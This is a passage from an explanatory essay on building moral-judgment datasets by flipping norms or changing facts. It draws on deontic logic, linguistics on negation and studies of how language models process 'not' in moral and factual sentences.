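The label here records the direction of a change. A weakened norm may still be true, so these labels don't convert directly into "agree" and "disagree".

Changing the facts doesn't get rid of artefacts. When Rudinger and colleagues hid the norm and gave a classifier only the added circumstance, it scored 71.6%, compared with 86.2% with the norm visible and 51.6% for always giving the same answer. A circumstance such as abuse probably weakens most norms about how to treat someone, so a classifier can often answer correctly without the norm. Similarly, a classifier given only the action from *Moral Stories*, without the norm or the situation, reaches 84%, where guessing would give 50%.

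Some of that 84% is legitimate, because many actions are wrong in almost any situation. But it also shows the tradeoff between the two methods. Flipping guarantees that the action alone scores 50%, though the verdict word alone may score more, and changing the facts does the reverse.

### Fitzgerald's edits to *Moral Stories*

*Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) uses both kinds of edit in one experiment. Fitzgerald trained a version of RoBERTa to label the actions in *Moral Stories* as moral or immoral, and it labeled 99.55% of the original test correctly. Fitzgerald then edited stories by hand to make contrast sets, which are groups of similar test items that show where a model draws the line. Some edits changed the facts so that the correct label changed. Others kept the same label but reversed the verdict in the norm or added a misleading verdict to the story.

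| Edit | Items | Correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | – | 99.6% |
| Norm reversed from bad to good | 41 | same | 97.7% |
| Norm reversed from good to bad | 27 | same | 100% |
| Story states the wrong verdict | 227 | same | 77.1% |
| Story hints at the wrong verdict | 101 | same | 59.4% |
| Any change of facts | 188 | reversed | 51.6% |
| – setting | 35 | reversed | 71.4% |
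| – behavior | 107 | reversed | 51.4% |
| – object | 23 | reversed | 26.1% |

One object edit concerns a child who gives her classmates cigarettes, under the norm "You should not pressure someone to start smoking". Fitzgerald replaced the cigarettes with candy cigarettes, which makes the gift harmless.

The classifier's 51.6% accuracy probably means that it changed its answer for about half of the edits, not that it was guessing. It was right about nearly all the original stories, and each edit reversed the correct label, so if its answers had never changed, its accuracy would have been close to zero. It seems to have changed its answer for only about a quarter of the edits that replaced an object.

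The numbers are rough because some groups are tiny and Fitzgerald alone labeled the edited stories. But the drop is far too large for a few disputed labels to explain. It supports the critics' claim that changing the facts makes a harder test than reversing the verdicts.

This evidence doesn't show that changed facts make better training data. The classifier had trained on 20,000 rows of *Moral Stories*, which consists of this kind of contrast, and it still missed half of the new contrasts. Word cues could also mislead it. Edits such as writing that Sam "behaves morally by shooting" a man over a parking space cut its accuracy to 77.1%.

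The results for reversed norms can also be used to argue for flipping. The classifier hardly reacted when a norm that condemned an action was rewritten to praise it. Fitzgerald suggests that a model that has learned to penalize murder may respond to "murder is good" much as it does to "murder is bad". The norm in *Moral Stories* is always sound, so a classifier can learn the norm's topic and ignore whether it praises or condemns the action. Flipped examples are designed to prevent this.

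### Cost, coverage and uncertain labels

Defenders can also argue that changing facts is slow and expensive. CondaQA took about seven months, 36 workers and more than 15 rounds of expert feedback. At $8 for each passage with its edits and questions, the dataset's 1,289 passages come to about $10,000, before bonuses and checking. Even when a model writes the examples, people still have to be paid to check the answers. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers, mostly to find out which generated questions were clear enough to use.

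A related problem is that not every norm has an obvious change of facts that reverses it, whereas a program can flip almost any norm that has a recognizable evaluative word. Fitzgerald tried to draw new settings, occupations and behaviors at random from a database of social norms, but many stories depended too heavily on their original details, so Fitzgerald had to write a change for each of those individually.

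The labels are also less certain. When Rudinger and colleagues showed the added circumstances to new workers, they confirmed 90.1% of those meant to strengthen a norm and 84.6% of those meant to weaken it. For another 10.2% of the intended weakeners, the workers didn't agree on any answer. Filtering out such contested cases, as Ohashi and colleagues did, makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the examples from which a model would learn most about where people's judgments change.

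Filtering can also upset the label balance. In the original Japanese training data, 53.8% of the sentences were acceptable. After expansion, 62.6% were, even though the model was asked for equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Flipping every norm once gives exactly 50%.

Critics can accept all of this and still say that a large number of cheap examples doesn't make up for missing information. But builders don't have to choose one method. They can change the facts first and then flip both versions:

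| | ...protect a friend's feelings | ...protect a drunk friend's feelings by letting him drive home |
|---|---|---|
| It is kind to... | agree | disagree |
| It is unkind to... | disagree | agree |

Each row and each column contains one "agree" and one "disagree", so neither the verdict word nor the action predicts the label by itself. A person decides the moral question about the drunk friend, and a program fills in the bottom row. The bottom-right label is the doubtful one, since some people would call letting him drive reckless but not unkind.

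## Whether a flipped sentence states the opposite moral view

"You should not eat meat" has at least two opposites, "you should eat meat" and "eating meat is permissible". Someone who regards diet as a personal choice rejects the first and accepts the second, so the right label depends on which opposite the program generates. *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority* (Kiehne, Kroll and Balke, 2022) uses this example to introduce a method of flipping norms based on deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission.

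### Required, optional and forbidden

Deontic logic usually starts from one operator, OB, which means "it is obligatory that". Let *p* stand for "you eat meat" and ¬ for "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) defines the other operators like this:

- **Permissible:** PE *p* = ¬OB ¬*p*. You have no duty to avoid meat.
- **Forbidden:** IM *p* = OB ¬*p*. You have a duty to avoid meat.
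- **Omissible:** OM *p* = ¬OB *p*. You have no duty to eat meat.
- **Optional:** OP *p* = ¬OB *p* ∧ ¬OB ¬*p*. You have no duty either way.

One can picture an obligatory action as one that happens in every acceptable way the world could go, a forbidden action as one that happens in none, and an optional action as one that happens in some but not others. Every action falls into exactly one of these three classes, provided that obligations never conflict. The table shows which sentences are true in each case.

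| If eating meat is... | You must eat meat | You may eat meat | You must not eat meat | You may go without meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| obligatory | true | true | false | false |
| optional | false | true | false | true |
| forbidden | false | false | true | true |

"You must not eat meat" and "you may eat meat" have different truth values in every row, so they are contradictories. "You must eat meat" and "you must not eat meat" are never both true, but both are false in the middle row, so they are contraries. The contradictory of a ban, PE *p*, is equivalent to OB *p* ∨ OP *p* and so covers two cases, while the contrary covers only OB *p*.

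A contrary is enough to flip a norm that people accept. If the original is true, its contrary must be false, so "disagree" is the right label. All of Delphi's original rules were labeled "agree", so replacing "kind" with "rude" was safe in principle even though the two words are only contraries. The method fails when people reject the original statement. Turning "you must eat meat" (disagree) into "you must not eat meat" (agree) gives the label "agree" to a ban that most people don't support. Changing the label from "disagree" to "agree" requires a contradictory.

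Swapping antonyms can also produce pairs that are both true. Given "It's not bad to wear a hat", a program that swaps "bad" for its antonym writes "it's not good to wear a hat" and labels it "disagree", but anyone who thinks hats are morally neutral accepts both sentences. Logicians call such pairs subcontraries. Builders can avoid them by checking whether a sentence already contains "not" and, if it does, removing the "not" instead of swapping antonyms.

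### "Should", "good" and "wrong not to"

Everyday verdicts don't match these operators exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend", which is reasonable advice. But if "ought" meant OB and "can" meant PE, the advice would amount to ¬OB *p* ∧ OB *p*, a contradiction. So "ought" seems weaker than "must", and "should" behaves much the same way. A person can therefore think that you should not eat meat but that it's permissible to. Flipping "you should not" to "it's permissible to" gives a true contradictory only if "should" means "must".

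Words of praise are further still from the operators. Volunteering for a risky job that others could do equally well is neither obligatory nor forbidden, but it's hardly a matter of indifference. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory, meaning that they go beyond duty, and standard deontic logic has no operator for them. This leaves three verdicts that are easy to confuse:

| Verdict | What it claims | Operator |
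|---|---|---|
| It's not wrong to help a stranger move house. | You may help. | PE *p* |
| It's wrong not to help a stranger move house. | You must help. | OB *p* |
| It's good to help a stranger move house. | Helping deserves praise. | none |

Most people would accept the first and third sentences and reject the second. A program that treats "good" as the opposite of "wrong" can easily turn a permission into praise, or praise into a duty.

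The assumption that obligations never conflict is also doubtful for real collections of norms. Kiehne and colleagues point to two norms in *Moral Stories*, the 2021 dataset of paired actions: "You shouldn't let animals suffer" and "You should not kill animals". A vet with a dying animal may be unable to follow both. If duties can conflict like this, "you must" and "you must not" can both be true of one action, so even when a norm is accepted, its contrary may also be true. Such cases are probably rare enough for a dataset builder to treat as noise.

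### Three places for "not"

The same ambiguities cause trouble for a theory in metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies what moral statements mean. Expressivists hold that "murdering is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and not a belief about a fact. They then have to explain why "murdering is wrong" and "murdering is not wrong" are inconsistent. Nicholas Unwin argued around 2000 that this is surprisingly hard, and Schroeder (2008), in *how expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, sets out why. A "not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that murdering is wrong", but in only two places in "Jon disapproves of murdering":

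| Sentence | What it tells us about Jon | Version with "disapproves" |
|---|---|---|
| Jon does not think that murdering is wrong. | He lacks this view, and may have no view. | Jon does not disapprove of murdering. |
| Jon thinks that murdering is not wrong. | He thinks it permissible. | none |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong. | He thinks it obligatory. | Jon disapproves of not murdering. |

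An expressivist might hope to fill the gap with disapproval of something else. Schroeder has a short proof that this can't work, which is easy to follow with meat:

1. Suppose "eating meat is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some act *x*. To conflict with disapproval of eating meat, *x* has to be incompatible with eating meat.
2. Likewise, "not eating meat is not wrong" has to express disapproval of some act *y* that is incompatible with not eating meat.
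3. Anyone doing *x* is therefore not eating meat, and anyone doing *y* is eating meat. So *x* and *y* are incompatible.
4. The two sentences should then conflict, but they don't. Anyone who thinks that eating meat is optional accepts both.

Expressivists usually respond by adding a second attitude, tolerance, for "not wrong". But they have to assume that tolerating something conflicts with disapproving of it, which is what they set out to explain. Schroeder thinks expressivists can solve the problem, but in only one way. *Does Contrary-Forming Predicate Negation Solve the Negation Problem?* (Mabrito 2018) argues that a rival solution by Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons is incomplete. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism* (2014) argues that the difficulty comes from the examples expressivists usually choose, and that the same puzzle arises outside ethics.

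A dataset builder doesn't need to settle this debate, but the three positions of "not" correspond to three things a "disagree" label can mean. A crowd worker who marks "it is wrong to eat meat" with "disagree" may have no view, may think eating meat is permissible, or may (very occasionally) think it's obligatory. Only the last two support a flipped example, "it is okay to eat meat", with the label "agree". Ordinary speech doesn't separate these cases. In Sailer's example, listeners take "I don't think Chris won" to mean "I think Chris didn't win". A person who says "I don't think it's wrong" may be reporting a considered view or merely the absence of one.

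### Why "not good" often means "bad"

Logically, "the talk wasn't good" allows that the talk was average, but most listeners would conclude that it was bad. Linguists call this negative strengthening, and it turns a contradictory into a contrary. Horn's *On the Contrary* describes it as a general tendency of language and includes an example about obligation. The French "il ne faut pas partir" literally means that one need not leave, but it has come to mean that one must not leave, so it moved from "omissible" to "forbidden" in the terms above. The English "you should not" has a similar reading.

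Negative strengthening has two main explanations. On Horn's account, speakers avoid harsh words out of politeness, so listeners suspect that a speaker who says "not good" means "bad". Politeness gives speakers no reason to avoid praise, so "not bad" shouldn't suggest "good" as strongly. On Manfred Krifka's account, listeners take a longer phrase to describe a less typical case. "Not large" then means somewhat small and "not small" means somewhat large, and the effect is equally strong for both.

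Alexandropoulou and Gotzner (2024) tested both accounts in *The Interpretation of Relative and Absolute Adjectives Under Negation*. They showed English speakers eight short scenarios in which someone describes several things, such as the rooms in a house, using a different adjective for each. Participants then rated each thing from 1 to 5. One experiment had 56 participants after exclusions and used pairs like "large" and "small", where something can be neither. The other had 55 participants and used pairs like "clean" and "dirty", where anything that isn't clean is at least slightly dirty.

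For the first group of adjectives, "not large" overlapped heavily with "small", while "not small" was further from "large". For "clean" and "dirty", the two directions did not differ reliably. Alexandropoulou and Gotzner conclude that negative strengthening requires a middle ground between the opposites, and that Horn's account fits their results better than Krifka's. For extreme adjectives, by contrast, participants mostly put "not gigantic" and "not tiny" near the middle of the scale.

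Politeness may not be the whole explanation. In *Is the asymmetry in negative strengthening the result of adjectival polarity*, Jeong, Potts and Degen had 231 people interpret sentences with four pairs of adjectives, including "good" and "bad". On a scale where 1 is the quality named and 0 is its opposite, plain positive adjectives averaged 0.87 and negated ones 0.22. The drop was smaller for negative adjectives, from 0.82 to about 0.29. The researchers also wrote scenarios in which the speaker wanted a quality that is usually undesirable, such as slow driving. If politeness were the only cause, the difference between positive and negative adjectives should have reversed. Instead it disappeared, which suggests that the adjectives also matter.

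None of these experiments used moral norms, but the results probably carry over because "kind" and "rude" have an obvious middle ground. If so, many people will hear "it is not kind to wear a hat" as an accusation of unkindness and reject it, although it's literally true if hats are neutral. For norms that people clearly accept, "disagree" is the right label on either reading. For neutral actions, a program that follows logic and a person who follows ordinary usage will give different labels. Replacing "not rude" with "kind" is riskier than replacing "not kind" with "rude", since listeners strengthen negated criticism less.

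### Consequences don't reverse with the sentence

Some datasets attach more than a verdict to a sentence, such as a reason or a likely consequence. A builder who flips the sentence must then also decide whether that reason or consequence still holds. *I'm Not Mad* (Jiang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for everyday events. If someone puts a potato in the oven, you can infer that the person wants to make dinner. If someone doesn't put the potato in the oven, the person may well still want to make dinner, so it could be a mistake to flip the inference too. People rarely mention what someone didn't do without a reason, and perhaps the potato went into the microwave.

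A rule can therefore negate an event but can't supply what follows from the negated event. Jiang and colleagues started from ATOMIC, a collection of events with their likely causes and effects, where only 2.1% of the events were negated. They made negated versions by inserting "not", by using other negative words such as "never" or "refuses", and by asking people for contradictions with no negative word (eating a salad in place of a hamburger). Crowd workers then wrote 627,042 new inferences for 22,483 of these events. Workers checked even the events made by inserting "not" and excluded the awkward ones.

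To see whether the new annotation helped, Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model to generate inferences, with and without it. People then judged whether the model's inferences were plausible:

| Events | Trained on ATOMIC | Trained on ATOMIC and the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 53.6% |
| Negated with "not" | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| Negated with other words | 36.9% | 46.9% |
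| Contradicted without a negative word | 46.7% | 50.7% |

The gap between original events and those with "not" shrank from 19 points to 8. The original model wrongly inferred, for example, that a person who opposes racism intends to be a racist. The model is old, and the scores measure commonsense inference, not moral judgment, but the problem with the data doesn't depend on the model. Delphi's flipped examples avoid this problem because their replies only restate the verdict ("no, it is kind"). A dataset with explanations of *why* something is kind would have to replace or remove the explanation in each flipped example.

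### Forbidding and not allowing

Survey researchers have known for more than 80 years that people don't treat logical opposites as opposites. In a study published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked Americans either whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy or whether it should forbid them. Not allowing a speech and forbidding it are the same policy, but CBS News reports that 75% would "not allow" the speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them. According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg's explanation was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested the same two verbs again in the 1970s.

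If the two groups of respondents were alike, at least 21% would have refused both to allow the speeches and to forbid them. This could mean that the questions measure different attitudes. Holleman (1999) tested this in two experiments, on environmental issues and on ethnic groups. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* concludes that the two questions are equally valid, and that the difference arises when people turn an attitude into an answer. Respondents are more willing to say "no, don't forbid it" than "yes, allow it", even when their attitudes are similar.

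For a dataset of majority views, this may not matter much. Most of Rugg's respondents opposed the speeches under either wording, so a program that changed "forbid" to "allow" and reversed the majority label would have been correct. If opposition had been slightly lower, the majority would have answered no to each question, and the flipped label would have been wrong. The problem affects datasets that record what share of people agree more. Reversing Rugg's 54% in favor of forbidding the speeches gives 46% in favor of allowing them, but the actual figure was only 25%.

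Reverse-worded questionnaire items raise a similar issue. A questionnaire about kindness might include "I am often rude" among statements like "I enjoy helping people". Designers add such items for much the same reason that Delphi's makers flipped norms: without them, a respondent who agrees with everything would appear extremely kind. Designers score these items in reverse, so rejecting "I am often rude" counts as a sign of kindness. This assumes that people who aren't rude are kind, when they may only be quiet.

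### Opposite and optional norms from *Moral Stories*

Kiehne and colleagues tried to respect the distinction between contraries and contradictories when they flipped the norms in *Moral Stories*. They wanted to know whether a language model could adopt the norms of a group that disagrees with the majority, as vegetarians do about meat. First they used the crowd workers' ratings in *Social Chemistry 101* to map each norm to an operator. "Bad" and "very bad" became forbidden, "good" and "very good" became obligatory, and "expected/OK" became optional.

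The contradictory of "forbidden" is "permissible", but English has no phrase that reliably means "either optional or obligatory". So they split it and made two new versions of each norm. In the first version, which this section calls the opposite norm, a forbidden action becomes obligatory or an obligatory one becomes forbidden. In the second, the action becomes optional. The labels of each story's two actions follow from the version:

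| Norm | Action that respects the original | Action that violates the original |
|---|---|---|
| Fat shaming is mean (original) | moral | immoral |
| It's okay to fat shame (optional) | moral | moral |
| It's good to fat shame (opposite) | immoral | moral |

The "immoral" label in the last row is questionable. Even if fat shaming were good, keeping quiet wouldn't necessarily be wrong, just as it isn't necessarily wrong not to volunteer for a risky job. The label is right only if "good" means "obligatory". Kiehne and colleagues defined it that way, but most people don't use the word like that. They also rewrote "it's not rude" as "it's nice" wherever they could, to rule out the reading that the act is optional. This makes the labels clearer by moving the sentence further from a plain denial of the original.

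Kiehne and colleagues trained a text-generating model on about 110,000 rules from *Social Chemistry 101* to join a judgment and an action into a grammatical sentence. To create the opposite norms, they replaced the judgment with one drawn at random from about 500 positive or 1,000 negative human-written expressions. This largely avoids the word cues that arise when many different judgments are replaced with "good" or "bad".

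**How good the new norms were.** Three graduate students checked a random sample of 200. A norm passed only if it was grammatical, kept the same action and reversed the judgment. By majority vote, about 95% passed, and with a sample of this size the true rate is probably between 92% and 98%. All three students rejected the same norm in only two cases, so most of the failures were debatable. These examples show what the students accepted and rejected:

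| Original | Version | Generated norm | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's wrong to ignore someone after a one-night stand. | opposite | It is ambitious to ignore someone after a one-night stand. | 0 of 3 |
| You shouldn't stop communicating with a friend. | opposite | It's bad to communicate with a friend. | 1 of 3 |
| Not tipping your server is rude. | opposite | You should not tip your server. | 3 of 3 |
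| Not tipping your server is rude. | optional | It is okay to tip your server. | 3 of 3 |

"Ambitious" is a positive word but not a moral verdict, which is a risk of drawing from a list of 500 expressions. The sentence about communicating opposes the original, but dropping the word "stop" changed the action. The last example also changed the action, from not tipping to tipping, and all three students accepted it. It's arguably the worst of the four, because anyone who thinks it's rude not to tip also thinks it's okay to tip, so it opposes the original only if "okay" means strictly optional. The 95% may therefore be slightly too high, at least for the optional norms.

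Kiehne and colleagues ran a partial-input test on BERT and RoBERTa to see whether the judgments revealed the labels. They compared a model that saw only the story's action with one that also saw the judgment ("it's rude") but not the behavior being judged ("laughing at others"). Adding the judgment made no statistically significant difference, so they conclude that models can't readily exploit the wording of the opposite norms. This is good evidence that careful sampling can remove word cues, but the test doesn't cover the optional norms, where words like "okay" always go with the label "moral".

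### What models learned from the three versions

Kiehne and colleagues trained seven models to decide whether an action is moral or immoral according to a given norm. The models date from 2019 to 2021 and the largest had 2.7 billion parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest as measures of ability, but they still help show what models learn from each kind of data. The table shows the accuracy of the best model, ALBERT, and the smallest, DistilBERT.

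| Model | Norms in training | Original norms | Opposite norms | Optional norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | original | 94.2% | 45.5% | 54.4% |
| ALBERT | opposite | 27.8% | 93.0% | 55.9% |
| ALBERT | all three | 90.8% | 88.1% | 99.6% |
| DistilBERT | original | 78.0% | 22.1% | 52.4% |
| DistilBERT | opposite | 23.6% | 77.0% | 49.4% |
| DistilBERT | all three | 70.0% | 65.1% | 99.6% |
| Either, without pre-training | all three | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100.0% |

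Models trained on the original norms did worse than chance on the opposite ones. As with Delphi's pairs, a model that gives the same answer to both members of a pair gets exactly one right, so its accuracies on the original and opposite norms add up to 100%. Any excess over 100% equals the share of pairs with both answers right minus the share with both wrong. DistilBERT's accuracies add up to 100.1%, as we would expect if the verdict in the norm had no effect on its answers. ALBERT's add up to 139.7%, so it got both answers right in at least 39.7% of pairs.

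DistilBERT's result fits Fitzgerald's finding that the predictions of a classifier trained on *Moral Stories* hardly changed when the norms were reversed. Training only on the opposite norms doesn't fix this. Models trained this way were nearly as accurate on their own norms, within 1.2 points, but mostly gave the wrong answers for the original ones.

Training on all three versions worked much better. DistilBERT's combined accuracy on original and opposite norms rose to 135.1%, and ALBERT's to 178.9%. ALBERT therefore got both answers right in at least 78.9% of pairs, about twice its earlier minimum. Accuracy on the original norms fell by 3.4 points for ALBERT and 8 for DistilBERT, which seems acceptable in exchange for models that use the norm they are given. These results are better evidence for flipping than Delphi's 98.0%, because they compare models trained with and without the flipped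 norms.

The same models failed when they started from random weights instead of pre-trained ones. They labeled every action "moral", which scores 50% on the original and opposite norms and 100% on the optional ones, or 66.7% overall. Kiehne and colleagues take this to mean pre-training is essential for handling conflicting norms. They also note that they trained both kinds of model for the same amount, and that longer training might have helped the ones without pre-training. The label balance probably made the failure more likely, since adding the optional norms made two thirds of all labels "moral".

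The results for optional norms show that a dataset containing only praise and blame doesn't teach models that both actions in a pair can be acceptable. Both are acceptable under an optional norm, so a model that condemns one action in every pair scores 50%. After training on the original norms, ALBERT scored 54.4% and DistilBERT 52.4%. They had learned to sort actions into right and wrong, and the phrase "it's okay to" barely changed how they did it. Training on the opposite norms didn't help, because those also make one action in each pair immoral. Models trained only on optional norms called every action moral, so they learned nothing about the original or opposite norms.

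The 99.6% after training on all three versions may reflect little more than recognizing "okay" and similar words. In a separate test, even a small version of BERT sorted norms into obligatory, forbidden and optional with about 98% accuracy. Kiehne and colleagues then combined such a classifier with a second model that predicts whether an action is an instance of the behavior in the norm, as eating a steak is an instance of eating meat. The combined system labels a match "immoral" if the behavior is forbidden and "moral" if it is obligatory. If the behavior is optional, the label is always "moral".

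This two-part system scored 90.1% on the original norms, 87.9% on the opposite ones and 99.2% on the optional ones, close to the results of ALBERT trained on all three. The second model was trained on stories with the judgments removed. Applying a stated norm is therefore largely a matter of understanding language, and doesn't require judging whether the norm is good. Flipping the norm only changes the rule for turning a match into a label.

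Kiehne and colleagues acknowledge that real groups may have more coherent norms than those a program produces by flipping sentences. Vegetarians reject one common view about food and keep most of the majority's other norms, whereas the opposite dataset includes norms in favor of laughing at others and against tipping. Good performance on this dataset shows that a model can follow unusual instructions, but not that it can represent the views of an actual minority.

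A dataset builder who wants to include optional actions can use the four "must" and "may" sentences from the meat example. For any action, two of those sentences are true and two are false, so the labels stay balanced without a block of data that contains only optional actions. "May" then appears with both labels, unlike "okay" in the data that Kiehne and colleagues used. Someone first has to decide whether each action is obligatory, optional or forbidden, because a two-way label like "agree" doesn't contain that information. The five-way ratings in *Social Chemistry 101* could supply a first guess, but a person would still have to separate actions that are good to do from those that are wrong not to do.

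## Whether language models register the change in meaning

The word "not" barely changed the predictions of early language models. In 2020 Allyson Ettinger tested BERT, a Google model from 2018, on short sentences with the last word missing. BERT correctly rated "bird" as more likely than "tree" to complete "A robin is a ...", but it did the same for "A robin is not a ...". It rated the false ending as more likely for every simple negated sentence in the test. Such a model treats "It is kind to share" and "It is not kind to share" almost identically, so a dataset builder couldn't rely on it to write or label flipped examples.

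Newer models do better but still often answer a negated question as if it were not negated. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks, producing questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is a correct answer. When the eight models tested had answered the original question correctly, they gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, had the highest rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 40% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%, though neither is its maker's strongest model.

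These questions are a little strange. A person who reads "What is not the capital of Spain?" might assume a typing mistake and answer "Madrid", and the models may sometimes do the same. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but those checks don't rule out this reading.

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, ran a similar test on four older models, using yes/no, multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. For 26% to 68% of all questions, depending on the model and format, the model answered the original correctly and gave the same answer to the negated version. On multiple-choice questions, the rate of this error was 37 points lower for the largest Llama 3.1 model than for the smallest. Training a small Qwen model to reason for longer cut its rate on open questions from 47% to 17%.

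Both studies found more repetition where a model's knowledge was stronger. Yoon and colleagues measured the strength of that knowledge by the model's confidence in its original answer, and Kim and colleagues by the popularity of the person or thing in the answer. If moral norms follow the same pattern, models would be most likely to miss a "not" in norms that almost everyone accepts. Neither study used moral statements, so this is only a guess.

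### What happens inside the model

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models respond to "not" internally even when they give the wrong answer. The researchers wrote 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a ..." and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ...", each with two candidate answers. Six open-weight models preferred the right answer for 92% to 97% of the ordinary prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the model's preference toward the answer that the negation made correct. This is a much easier standard, because even a shift far too small to change the answer counts.

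A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and components called attention heads carry information from one word to another. In the middle layers, Zhou and colleagues found heads that carry a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas", for example, promotes the word "solid". In later layers, other heads promote words associated with the phrase as if it weren't negated, which leads to completions like "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". When the researchers disabled attention from a chosen layer onward, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results.

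Yoon and colleagues describe a different process, in which "not" weakens the attention heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthens those that retrieve its category, such as cities. Other components then promote a member of that category that the model favors, such as Paris. The same process occurs when the model fails, but too weakly. One important head's attention to the words that point to the original answer fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Models also failed more often when the original answer was itself the one they favored.

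The two accounts may differ because they involve different kinds of questions. "Not a gas" leaves only a few possibilities, so a model can construct an opposite, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities. Moral verdicts are closer to the gas example. If models handle them the same way, they may turn "not kind" into "unkind", just as they turn "not gas" into "solid" and overlook liquids. Human listeners similarly strengthen "not good" to "bad".

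Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method. They compare the model's scores for each possible next word with and without "not", and multiply the difference by a factor β:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

They choose the smallest β, starting from 1, that puts another word ahead of the original answer by a margin that is larger when the model was more confident. They then train the model to match these targets. The table compares this with two standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy given answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer one answer in a pair to the other. All three methods used one benchmark for training, and the results are for the other five.

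| Gemma 3 12B | Changed its answer | New answer in the right category | Diversity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| New method | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model rely on a small set of stock alternatives. DPO taught it to avoid the original answer but not what to replace it with, and almost half of its new answers were of the wrong type. DPO looks best if judged by the first column alone.

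### Knowing what "not" applies to

To understand a negated sentence, a model has to notice "not" and work out which part of the sentence it negates. *Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee et al., 2025) tests this by giving models 1,261 sentences with four rewrites each and asking which rewrite is the negation. One wrong option negates a subordinate part of the sentence, one is a paraphrase, and one conflicts with the original without negating it, as "born in Italy" conflicts with "born in France". The paper labels these conflicts contradictions, though logically they are contraries. It gives "happy" and "unhappy" the same label, so by its standard, swapping "kind" for "rude" isn't negation either.

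Without worked examples, the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly 46% to 54% of the time, depending on the format and instructions. Five examples reduced this to between 33% and 37%. Larger models generally did better. More than 70% of Llama's errors without examples were choices that negated the wrong part of the sentence. In a moral dataset, the same error would turn "It is kind to visit a friend who is ill" into "It is kind to visit a friend who is not ill". Most people would accept the second sentence too, so an automatic "disagree" label would be wrong.

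So and colleagues also noticed this problem when they tried to use language models to write the test. The models often negated a subordinate clause even when told not to, so people wrote all the negations by hand. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, point to a possible reason. In two small models, they found an internal representation of the task "find the negative word" that worked well when they transferred it to new prompts, but the representation of "find what the word applies to" worked much less well.

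### "They should" and "they should not"

Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, but a model's answers to the same dilemma should still be consistent. Elkins and Chun tested this with 16 models and 14 dilemmas from medicine, finance, law, business, education, science and war. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked at a store that would be easy to rob. They gave each model either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store" and asked it to answer "agree" or "disagree". They also wrote two longer versions for each dilemma. Each model answered each version 30 times, which gave about 27,000 responses.

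Elkins and Chun count agreement with "They should X" and disagreement with "They should not X" as apparent endorsement of X. If a model agrees with the first sentence at rate *p*₀ and the second at rate *p*₁, its two endorsement rates are *p*₀ and 1 − *p*₁. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest endorsement rate across the versions minus the lowest, so it is 0 if the wording made no difference and 1 if it completely reversed the apparent endorsement.

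The index has no sign, so they add a second measure, *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1. For the two short sentences, this equals the difference between the endorsement rates, *p*₀ − (1 − *p*₁). It is negative if the model tends to reject both sentences and positive if it tends to accept both.

| Apparent endorsement of X | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should X | 24% | 25% | 37% |
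| They should not X | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| They should [reach a goal] even if it means they must X | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| They should not [reach a goal] if it means they must X | 100% | 57% | 44% |
| *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1 | −0.54 | −0.08 | +0.16 |

The 77% figure is how often the small models disagreed with the statement that someone *shouldn't* do the action, not how often they recommended the action.

The two longer sentences change more than a "not", because they add a goal, such as saving the daughter, and a condition. Someone could easily reject "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store" out of concern for the daughter, without approving of robbery. The 100% in the table is therefore weak evidence of a problem with negation, and Elkins and Chun don't attribute it to negation alone. But their ranking of individual models uses all four sentences. Its index runs from 0.18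 for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.86 for two of the small open models. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, so not all the unstable models were small open ones. Turning on reasoning lowered the index for Grok 4.1 from 0.47 to 0.20.

A companion audit, *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), has the same weakness in a stronger form. Elkins and Chun tested 23 models on 14 dilemmas with the same four types of sentence and found an average swing of 0.52. They call the four versions "logically equivalent", but even the two short sentences are only contraries, meaning that both can be false. Some of the 0.52 may therefore reflect reasonable answers to different questions.

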